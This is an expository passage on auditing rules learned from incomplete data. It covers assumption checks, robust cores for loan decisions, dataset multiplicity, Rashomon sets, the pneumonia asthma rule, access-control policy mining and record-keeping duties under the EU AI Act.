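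The second check tests all the assumptions together against all the constraints. A pass proves that the assumptions are compatible with the constraints under the declared definition of "satisfies", but not that the constraints are correct or complete. The auditor should also add male(kathy) and confirm that the program rejects it, because a checker that accepts everything would also pass the assumptions. If the system learned the constraint from kathy's example, as ACL did, the rejection confirms that the program applies the constraint but adds no evidence that the constraint is correct.

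Next, the auditor withdraws the assumptions one at a time. Without male(david), father(david, steve) no longer follows, while father(john, mary) still does. A conclusion that still follows doesn't need the withdrawn assumption, but it may need at least one of several. Suppose the learner had also assumed that david is a husband, and the background knowledge stated that husbands are male. Then father(david, steve) would still follow if either assumption were removed, but not if both were. A truth maintenance system reveals this dependence because its labels list every sufficient set of assumptions.

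The fourth check tests the rule on the other completions. Two completions satisfy the constraint, but the rule fits the labelled pairs only in the one where david is male. If the constraints are correct, a rule that fits the labelled pairs in every admissible completion fits them whatever the missing values are. A program can search for a completion in which the rule fails, as Z3 did for the ABD benchmark.

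Finally, the auditor compares assumed facts with facts found later. If david's birth certificate lists him as male, that assumption was true. When a system has made thousands of assumptions, the auditor can investigate a random sample. If all 59 assumptions in a sample prove correct, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the total are false, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Facts that happen to turn up are not a random sample, and the auditor often cannot test why the others are missing using the recorded data alone.

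Only this last check compares the assumptions with the world, so it is the one that can refute the rule about sons.

### Evidence that arrives later

An auditor who tries different ways of filling in the missing facts treats them all as unknown at once. But in many organisations, evidence arrives one item at a time, and each item can reverse a decision. Li (2026), in *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations*, studies how hard it is to find evidence that makes a decision safe from reversal.

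The main example is a loan. A bank approves applicants with a stable income and low debt. A recent default defeats the approval, and a verified guarantor restores it. For an applicant with a stable income and low debt, the decisions are:

| Also disclosed | Decision |
|---|---|
| nothing | approve |
| recent default | reject |
| verified guarantor | approve |
| recent default and verified guarantor | approve |

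An undisclosed field counts as absent, so the approval in the first row depends on a closed-world assumption about defaults. That assumption is missing from the stated reason, "stable income and low debt".

Let t be the set of all fields that may eventually be disclosed in a case, and A(s) the decision when the disclosed fields are s. A set X is a robust core if

```
A(s) = A(t)   for every s with X ⊆ s ⊆ t
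```

If t contains all four fields, the smallest robust core is stable income, low debt and a verified guarantor. Once the bank has these three, learning of a default does not change the decision. If t includes the default but no guarantor, the decision is a rejection, and the default alone is a robust core.

Li proves that approvals are harder to audit than rejections:

| Question | Rejected case | Approved case |
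|---|---|---|
| Is this set a robust core? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a robust core of at most a given size? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

To verify a core for a rejection, a program only has to confirm that the core blocks every route to approval. For an approval, it has to confirm that no combination of later disclosures could lead to a rejection.

These results assume that someone has compiled the rules into a list of all the points at which one more disclosure switches the decision. This list can be exponentially longer than the rules. In the four-field example, the decision switches to approval at three sets of fields and to rejection at one. Li also audits an eight-field version, which adds a fraud flag and a high debt ratio, among others. There, the decision switches to approval at 41 sets and to rejection at 54. For an applicant whose guarantor had restored the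 approval, the audit returned the same three-field reason and the two disclosures that would still defeat it, a high debt ratio and a fraud flag.

Li then measured robust cores exactly for decision trees trained on data about credit, income and breast cancer. With 12 yes-or-no fields, the median core had two to four fields, and the largest had five. A simple greedy search found a smallest core in at least 98.3% of approved cases. In artificial examples built to be difficult, the core contained half the fields. The small cores are encouraging, but 12 fields allow only 4,096 combinations. Li does not claim that the method scales to large systems.

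A robust core also protects only against the disclosures in t. If the bank leaves fraud flags out of t, a core can pass the audit and still fail when someone discovers a fraud. So the auditor has to examine the list of fields as critically as the list of constraints.

### Which evidence to check first

Some evidence cannot affect the decision, so an auditor with limited time should start with the evidence that can. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, trained a language model to identify it in written cases. In their cases, a condition is satisfied, not satisfied or unknown. One of their examples requires an applicant to be a resident and to have a job:

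| Residency | Decision if employed | Decision if not employed |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | yes | no |
| Not satisfied | no | no |
| Unknown | insufficient evidence | no |

A mistake about residency can change the decision for an employed applicant but not for an unemployed one.

To produce training data, Zhang and colleagues changed one piece of evidence at a time. They either deleted it or had another language model edit the case, for example by reversing the meaning of the evidence. The rule and the other evidence stayed the same. This gave 6,913 pairs of cases from collections of contracts and eligibility rules, with labels for the condition and the decision before and after each edit. During training, the model predicts a decision for each state of the condition, and a fixed formula combines these predictions:

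```
P(decision changes) = Σ P(state) × P(different decision | state)
```

Suppose that after an edit, residency is satisfied with probability 0.2, not satisfied with 0.5 and unknown with 0.3. The decision then changes with probability 0.8 for an employed applicant and 0 for an unemployed one.

In the main test, the trained model was given only the original case and had to predict whether changing one piece of evidence could alter the decision. It was right in 68.3% of 207 cases, compared with 63.8% for the best rival method and 60.1% for the same model without this training. Always answering that the change could not alter the decision would score 58.9%. The model did much better when it received both versions of the evidence and the original decision, detecting changed decisions with a balanced accuracy of 90.8%, a measure that gives changed and unchanged cases equal weight. But it also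 reported false changes after harmless edits, such as paraphrases, 6.3 percentage points more often than the best rival.

An accuracy of 68% may help to order a queue of documents, but it is too low to justify leaving any unread. The rules in the study join conditions only with "and" or "or". If a clerk has entered the state of each condition, a program can work out exactly which conditions matter by trying all three states. A learned model is therefore useful only for getting from the text to the conditions.

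### Predictions under other versions of the data

The five checks keep the rule fixed. But if the data had been different, the learner might have produced another rule and different predictions for new cases. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, call this dataset multiplicity. The auditor declares a set M(D) of plausible versions of the dataset D. A prediction for a case x is ε-robust if

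```
|A(D′)(x) − A(D)(x)| ≤ ε   for every D′ in M(D)
```

where A(D) is the model that the learning algorithm A produces from D.

In one example, a model predicts a salary of $73,000 for a new employee. If the company may have underpaid each woman in the training data by up to $10,000, the prediction could be anywhere from $68,000 to $83,000. The prediction is therefore robust within a tolerance of ε = $10,000 but not ε = $5,000. The set of possible datasets, M(D), can also account for missing records, for example by allowing up to 20 additional people from an under-represented group. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) similarly defines a range of predictions from all the models trained on the possible datasets.

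Retraining on every version is rarely practical, but linear regression has a shortcut. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. If two women's salaries have weights of 0.3 and 0.2, raising both by $10,000 raises the prediction by $5,000. To find the largest possible change from k wrong labels, a program selects the k labels with the greatest effect. Meyer and colleagues used this method to measure the percentage of test cases whose predicted class could not change:

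| Labels that may be wrong | Mortgage approved | Income over $50,000 | Handwritten 1 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 88.1 | 81.4 | 96.3 |
| 1% | 61.3 | 50.7 | 84.4 |
| 2% | 33.7 | 23.3 | 60.8 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 1.7 | 13.1 |

If 1% of labels may be wrong, about half the income predictions could change. This is the worst case, in which the errors fall on the labels that matter most for each person, so random errors would change far fewer predictions. If a person's prediction passes the test, no permitted set of errors could have changed it.

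The result depends on the declared set. If up to 12% of the income labels may be wrong, no prediction is robust. If only Black people's labels can be wrong, and only by understating their income, over 95% of predictions are robust, partly because Black people make up less than 2% of that dataset. If only White people's labels can be wrong, and only by overstating their income, over 60% are robust. Both restrictions describe the same suspected inequality, the first as underpayment of Black people and the second as overpayment of White people. Meyer and colleagues conclude that no choice of set is neutral and that experts have to make it.

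The family data are small enough to relearn the rule by hand. If david is male, the natural rule fits. If david and ellen are female and mary and steve are male, the learner can return "parents of sons are fathers" instead. Both rules classify a man with a son as a father, but only the second also classifies a woman with a son as a father. If david is female and steve and ellen have the same sex, no rule without names fits, so the auditor must also decide how to count versions of the data that yield no rule.

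### Many rules that fit equally well

Completing the data doesn't always determine which rule to choose. If the completed data lists david, mary and steve as male and ellen as female, the natural rule and the rule about sons both fit every labelled example.

A Rashomon set is a set of models that perform about equally well. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all the models of a given type whose error is within ε of a satisfactory reference model's error. If the reference model is wrong in 20% of cases and ε is one percentage point, a model with an error rate of 20.5% belongs to the set. Models in the set can still make different predictions for the same person. *VAR* (2025) credits the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman and cites theoretical work showing that noise produces large Rashomon sets and that finite data make several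 equally good models inevitable.

A rule can pass every check even though an equally good rule gives some people the opposite decision. The builder's reason for choosing one rule over the other is a further assumption and should be recorded. The auditor can also list the alternative rules and identify the people whose decision depends on the choice. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing every alternative is feasible for small decision trees and rule sets but generally intractable. The algorithm in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) finds almost all of the good trees with far less time and memory than a complete search.

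A long list can overstate how much the trees disagree. A tree that tests for a fever and then a cough can make the same decisions as one that tests them in the opposite order. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) converts trees to a common logical form and finds many such duplicates in the Rashomon sets of four datasets. An auditor should therefore count trees that always make the same decisions as one tree.

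### When the rules only describe a network

If a neural network makes the decisions and the rules only describe it, the auditor also has to compare the rules with the network's behaviour. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, shows that good results on other checks can't replace this comparison. Liu trained eight networks with different random seeds on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm. A program divided the possible situations into cells and recorded each network's usual action in each cell, which gave rules such as "in cell 17, push left".

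Liu tested six properties separately. On the pole task, the results were:

| Property | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | The record is unaltered and replays exactly | passed |
| Lossless coding | The compressed record restores the original | passed |
| Rule coverage | Steps at which some rule applied | 98.3% |
| Behavioural agreement | Two networks choose the same action in new situations | 51.4% |
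| Composition quality | Average score of the eight networks' combined rules, out of 500 | 206 |
| Value-model reliability | Average score when estimated action values guide the choice, out of 500 | 9 |

To check trace integrity, the program computes a short code, or hash, from each entry and the previous hash, so changing one entry invalidates every later hash. When Liu altered one reward in a copy of the record, the check failed at the first step. The program also repeated more than a million recorded steps and got identical results. These checks prove that the record matches what the simulator does when it repeats the recorded actions, but not that the original recorder was honest or that the rules explain the network.

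The result for behavioural agreement is the most important for an auditor. The two networks' rule sets had an overlap of 0.58 (shared rules divided by all distinct rules in the two sets), and their rules prescribed the same action in all 77 cells that both sets covered. Yet in 10,000 new situations, the networks chose the same one of two actions only 51.4% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses agree. Liu suggests that the cells may be too coarse for a rule to describe what the network does in most situations within its cell. The test involved only one pair of networks on one task, but it is enough to show that rule overlap doesn't guarantee similar behaviour.

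In the arm task, the networks drew their actions at random from learned probabilities during training but always took their preferred action in the test. Rules built from the training record scored −443 on average, where −500 is the minimum. Rebuilding them from the networks' preferred actions raised the score to −142. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the system ran the same way when it produced the records as it does in use.

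### Using the rules as the model

To avoid mismatches between a model and its explanation, Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models*, recommends making high-stakes decisions with models that are interpretable by construction. An explanation whose predictions sometimes differ from a network's is wrong about the network in those cases, while one whose predictions always match could replace the network.

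The many-good-rules problem helps Rudin's case against the usual worry that simple models lose accuracy, because a large set of good models is more likely to contain a simple one. *Falling Trees* (2026) cites proofs that simpler models can compete with complex ones on noisy data in tables. Heile and colleagues point out that experts can also choose among the good models using knowledge that is hard to express as a formula. For example, anyone who knows what a father is would reject the rule about sons. Rudin's case is weaker for images, because a rule about pedestrians still needs a network to detect them.

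A readable rule can hide a false assumption. The earlier rule with "not female" is short, and if it makes the decisions itself, there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent it. But it classifies mothers whose sex is unrecorded as fathers. "Lecturers are poor" is just as readable, although the data include no measure of poverty. Replacing a network with either rule would remove the risk of a misleading explanation but keep the false assumption.

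Networks can depend on the same gaps in less visible ways, so this objection doesn't favour them. It does mean that an auditor needs the assumptions behind each conclusion, such as not_female(anna), as well as the text of the rule, because those assumptions are claims about particular people that someone can check.

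## Learned rules in use and the duties to document them

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to predict which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. One of their programs learned this rule:

```
lower_risk(X) if has_asthma(X)
```

Asthma in fact makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* how the rule linking asthma to lower risk arose. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. The rule correctly described the patients in the data, but a doctor who followed it would have sent home people who needed intensive care.

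### The assumption behind the asthma rule

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on 14,199 hospital patients, about 11% of whom died. One method was a rule learner that Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. A typical rule predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5. Neither paper prints the asthma rule. Caruana, who had worked on the 1997 study, reported it later.

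The clinicians wanted at most about 1% of the patients labelled "low risk" to die. When both kinds of error had the same weight, the rules labelled 4,305 of the 4,352 test patients low risk, and 422 of those 4,305 died (9.8%). Ambrosino and colleagues then gave a "low risk" label on a patient who died 30 times the weight of a "high risk" label on a survivor. With these weights, the rules labelled 1,521 patients low risk, and 15 of them died (1.0%).

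These figures describe deaths in hospital, because the database contained nobody who was treated at home. Using them to decide whom to send home requires a further assumption, which both papers state. Written as a rule, it is:

```
low_risk_at_home(X) if low_risk_in_hospital(X)
```

Patients with asthma violate this assumption, but testing the models on more hospital patients could not reveal the violation. Judging by error rates, the models appeared to be as good as the data allowed, because all eight methods were within one percentage point of each other and a neural network's error hardly fell after the first 3,000 training cases.

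The declaration would have exposed the problem if it had stated, more specifically, that patients whom the model classifies as low risk received only ordinary hospital care. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients with asthma went directly to intensive care, where 36 died, and that 20 of the other 100 died on ordinary wards. The overall death rate is 5.6%, about half the average in the study, so the asthma rule fits the data. But the assumption is false for the 900 patients who went to intensive care. A program could detect this from the hospitals' intensive care records, without data on patients at home.

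The 46 findings that the models could use did not include intensive care, with good reason, since a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient does not yet know what treatment will follow. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) calls the use of such later information a leak. An auditor may therefore need records, such as those of intensive care, that the learner was right not to use.

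The original assumption is harder to test directly. Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical to choose at random who goes home, because some severely ill patients would miss treatment they needed. They proposed instead to choose at random which doctors could consult the model. If those doctors treated more patients at home and their patients did at least as well, that result would support using the model. They also planned to study records of patients treated in both settings.

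### Repairing the rule or rejecting the model

The researchers could have deleted the asthma rule, but according to Caruana and colleagues, it mattered mainly as evidence about the neural networks, the most accurate models in the project. Since the rule learner had found the pattern, the networks almost certainly had too, and they might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. For example, pregnancy might appear to lower risk if pregnant women also received unusually intensive care. The researchers therefore judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each finding a weight. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

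Someone who read all the rules would have caught the problem with asthma but missed similar problems with other conditions. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues used the same data to train a model that shows the effect of each finding as a graph. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* notes that the rule learner of the 1990s had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The declared assumption covers all these patients, whether or not a rule mentions their condition.

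Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma graph or redrawing it by hand. Lasko and colleagues object that this treats the wrong problem, because the model predicts who survives with hospital care, while the doctors are asking who would survive without it. They add that later accounts overlooked the assumption the original researchers stated. Their objection is convincing. Removing the graph only makes the model treat patients with asthma like similar patients without it, although asthma raises their risk at home. Redrawing the graph requires an estimate of that risk, which the hospital data cannot provide.

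### A zero with two meanings

A second problem with the pneumonia database was that it recorded a finding as zero both when the value was normal and when the medical record did not mention it, as Cooper and colleagues explain in a note under their list of variables. "Asthma: no" therefore meant only that nobody had recorded asthma, as under the closed-world assumption.

In the later model, heart rate is zero for 91% of the patients. The model also predicts a lower risk for patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure that can indicate kidney damage. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order this test for patients who look healthy. A rule that appears to depend on a blood value may therefore depend partly on a doctor's first impression. The rule would lose that information in a hospital that tests everyone.

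Even recorded values can mean different things at different hospitals. Lasko and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model from Epic, a medical records software company. The model did worse on new data at least partly because sepsis was defined more carefully in that data. Hospitals may also use different codes for equivalent laboratory tests. A declaration for a medical rule must therefore define each predicate as well as list the permitted assumptions.

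### Access rules learned from logs

Policy mining in computer security closely parallels rule learning from incomplete data. An organisation's access control policy determines which users may perform which actions on which files or systems. In attribute-based access control, the policy consists of rules about properties of users and resources, such as "traders may read the trade ledger". Policy mining learns such rules from existing permissions or logs of past requests. Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, compare the task to inductive logic programming (ILP) and translate it into a form that the ILP system Progol can process.

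A log contains only the requests people made. Suppose a company has 60 traders and 40 technicians. The log shows that 50 traders asked to read the ledger and got access, and one technician asked and was refused. The other 49 employees never asked.

| Rule | Share allowed among logged requests | Share allowed if unseen requests count as denied | Permissions granted without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
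| All staff may read the ledger | 50/51 = 0.98 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 49 |
| Traders may read the ledger | 50/50 = 1.00 | 50/60 = 0.83 | 10 |

A learner that looks only at logged requests and accepts rules scoring above 0.95 could give all 40 technicians access to the ledger. A learner that counts unseen requests as denied and requires a score of 0.90 would reject even the rule for traders. The log doesn't show which treatment is right. Technicians who didn't ask may have known they would be refused, in which case the missing requests differ systematically from the recorded ones.

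*The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) builds a compromise into the score that its method minimises:

```
L(G, I) = λ₀ ‖I‖ + L₁(G, I) + L₂(G, I)
```

Here G is the log and I is the policy. The first term penalises complicated policies, the second favours policies that generalise well, and the third penalises policies that allow too many requests absent from the log. The balance between the last two terms amounts to an assumption about requests that nobody has made. The terms of this score are as important to an auditor as the list of rules.

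*Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (Cotrini Jimenez, 2019) presents Rhapsody, an algorithm that finds exactly the rules that meet its definitions of significant, reliable and succinct. Earlier algorithms could not guarantee this. The thesis also presents Unicorn, a more general method, and reports that Unicorn's miner for attribute-based rules outperforms Rhapsody. Both methods ignore how often a request occurs, so a permission used once by mistake counts as much as one used a thousand times.

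Cotrini Jimenez observes that users promptly notice when they lack a permission they need, whereas some may see an unnecessary permission as an opportunity. A policy that grants too many permissions can therefore run for years without a complaint, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that its rules are right.

The existing decisions may also be wrong. In one example from the thesis, users should have exactly the permissions that belong to their own department. By mistake, the system gives Bob a permission from another department and denies Charlie one from his own. A miner that reproduces the current permissions perfectly will reproduce both mistakes. To find them, an auditor needs the organisation's security policy as well as the log.

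### When a user's attributes are unknown

Bui and Stoller (2020), in *Learning Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control Policies with Unknown Values*, study the opposite problem, assuming that the list of permissions is complete but that some facts about users and resources are missing. They distinguish "unknown" from "none". A student whose adviser is "none" has no adviser, while a student whose adviser is "unknown" may have one.

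Suppose that a company wants to keep a report from anyone who works for a rival:

```
may_read(X, report) if not employer(X, rival)
```

If the program treats an unknown employer as "not the rival", it gives the report to everyone whose employer is not recorded. This is the same mistake as classifying anna as a father because nobody recorded that she is female. Bui and Stoller avoid it with a logic with three truth values: true, false and unknown. The negation of "unknown" is also "unknown", and the system grants access only if the whole rule is true.

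This is a skeptical criterion, but like witnessing in implicit learning, it is stricter than necessary. For example, it treats "X works for the rival or does not" as unknown when the employer is missing, even though that statement is always true. The method can therefore refuse access unnecessarily, but a missing attribute alone cannot cause it to grant access wrongly.

To learn such rules, the algorithm repeats these steps:

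1. It builds a decision tree in which each test has separate branches for true, false and unknown.
2. It turns each path that ends in "permit" into a candidate rule.
3. If a candidate contains a condition such as "clearance is unknown", it tries to delete the condition or replace it with another. The result must not permit any request that the data exclude.
4. If neither works, it discards the candidate and builds the next tree without that attribute.

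The third step is necessary because a rule that requires the clearance to be unknown would withdraw access as soon as somebody recorded the clearance. If some permissions remain uncovered after the maximum number of rounds, the algorithm writes a separate rule for each one, using all of that permission's known attributes. Such a rule fits the data but may describe only that one case.

Sometimes no rule fits the data. Suppose one trader with an unknown clearance may open a file, while another trader, identical except that he is recorded as having no clearance, may not. If the first trader also turns out to have no clearance, the two will have the same attributes but different permissions. No formula in three-valued logic can allow the first and refuse the second. This conflict could alert an administrator to a permission that depends on a fact missing from the records.

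Bui and Stoller report that their method finds the desired rules as well as earlier methods do when all attributes are known, and that it remains effective when a significant percentage are unknown. They tested it on policies whose correct rules they already knew, but nobody at Bob and Charlie's company has a set of correct rules to compare the learned ones against.

They suggest that future versions could infer missing attributes from the permissions, a form of abduction. This could also hide errors. If Bob has a trader's permission by mistake and his department is missing, the system could explain the permission by assuming that he is a trader, and so count a security error as evidence for the rule. An auditor could catch this by checking the assumption against the personnel records, if the system had stored it.

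More recent papers continue to work on both problems. *An Approach for Handling Missing Attribute Values in Attribute-Based Access Control* (2025) addresses incomplete attributes, and *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) aims to produce policies that people can understand.

### Drafts and tighter policies

Many commercial products support attribute-based rules, but the rules they enforce were not necessarily learned by a program. Bui and Stoller describe the output of policy mining as a draft that can reduce the cost of moving to a new system. In 2019, Cotrini Jimenez wrote that organisations still maintained their policies by hand.

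A program can tighten an existing policy instead of writing a new one. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues do this for the policy language of Amazon Web Services in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*. Their method takes a user-written policy, examines which permissions an application has used, and looks for the least permissive local change to the policy.

The main risk here is removing necessary access rather than granting unnecessary access. The new policy is more restrictive than the old one, so it does not extend access to new people. But the method treats an unused permission as unnecessary, which is wrong if an application prepares an annual report in December and the log ends in June. The natural assumption to declare is that the log covers a full cycle of the application's work, which an administrator can check using the dates in the log and a list of scheduled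 tasks. If the assumption is false, somebody will notice when the report fails in December, whereas the technicians' unnecessary access to the ledger would go unnoticed.

### What the law asks builders to record

The EU's AI Act can cover a learned rule while excluding an identical rule that a person wrote, because its recitals include systems that learn from data and exclude those whose rules come solely from people. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness.

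Article 10(2), as adopted in 2024, covers the formulation of assumptions about the data for such systems, in particular what the data are supposed to measure and represent. Builders also have to identify gaps or shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance with the Act, and say how to address them. The pneumonia study shows how useful this could be. It used deaths in hospital to represent the risk at home, which is the kind of assumption the article describes. Its data also had a shortcoming, because a zero could mean "normal" or "not recorded".

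Article 11 and Annex IV also require technical documentation. The table compares these provisions with the records needed to audit a learned rule.

| Record for an audit | Closest requirement in the Act |
|---|---|
| Version of the data | The origin, scope and main characteristics of the data |
| Abducibles and permitted conditions | The system's general logic, main design choices and assumptions |
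| Integrity constraints and the meaning of "satisfies" | No specific requirement |
| Assumptions made for each example | No specific requirement |
| Rules, labels and assumptions withdrawn during learning | Labelling and cleaning procedures, but no list of withdrawn rules |

A builder could therefore describe the general assumptions in prose without recording that the system assumed male(david). Such a document would help an expert question the choice of data, but a program could not use it to repeat the derivation or test the constraints. The Act requires builders to keep the documentation available to the authorities but does not require them to publish it, so an outside researcher may not see it.

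Bank supervisors in the United States took a similar approach in 2011, when they issued guidance on model risk. They told banks to document a model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works, its limitations and its key assumptions. They also called for critical review by people independent of the model's developers. Such a review resembles an audit of a learned rule, but the supervisors did not require banks to state assumptions in a form that a program can check.

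Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by a decision a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted an existing right under data protection law in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result could help.

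For a learned rule, such an explanation may have to include how the rule treats missing facts. Suppose a lender rejects applicants unless it has a record of stable income. Telling an applicant "your income is not stable" would be wrong if the field is blank. A better explanation is that the system treated the missing record as a "no" and a record of stable income would have led to approval. The applicant can then supply the missing record, and an auditor can count how many other rejections depend on the same assumption.

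The lender may object that the details are a trade secret. Under the ruling, it must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see.
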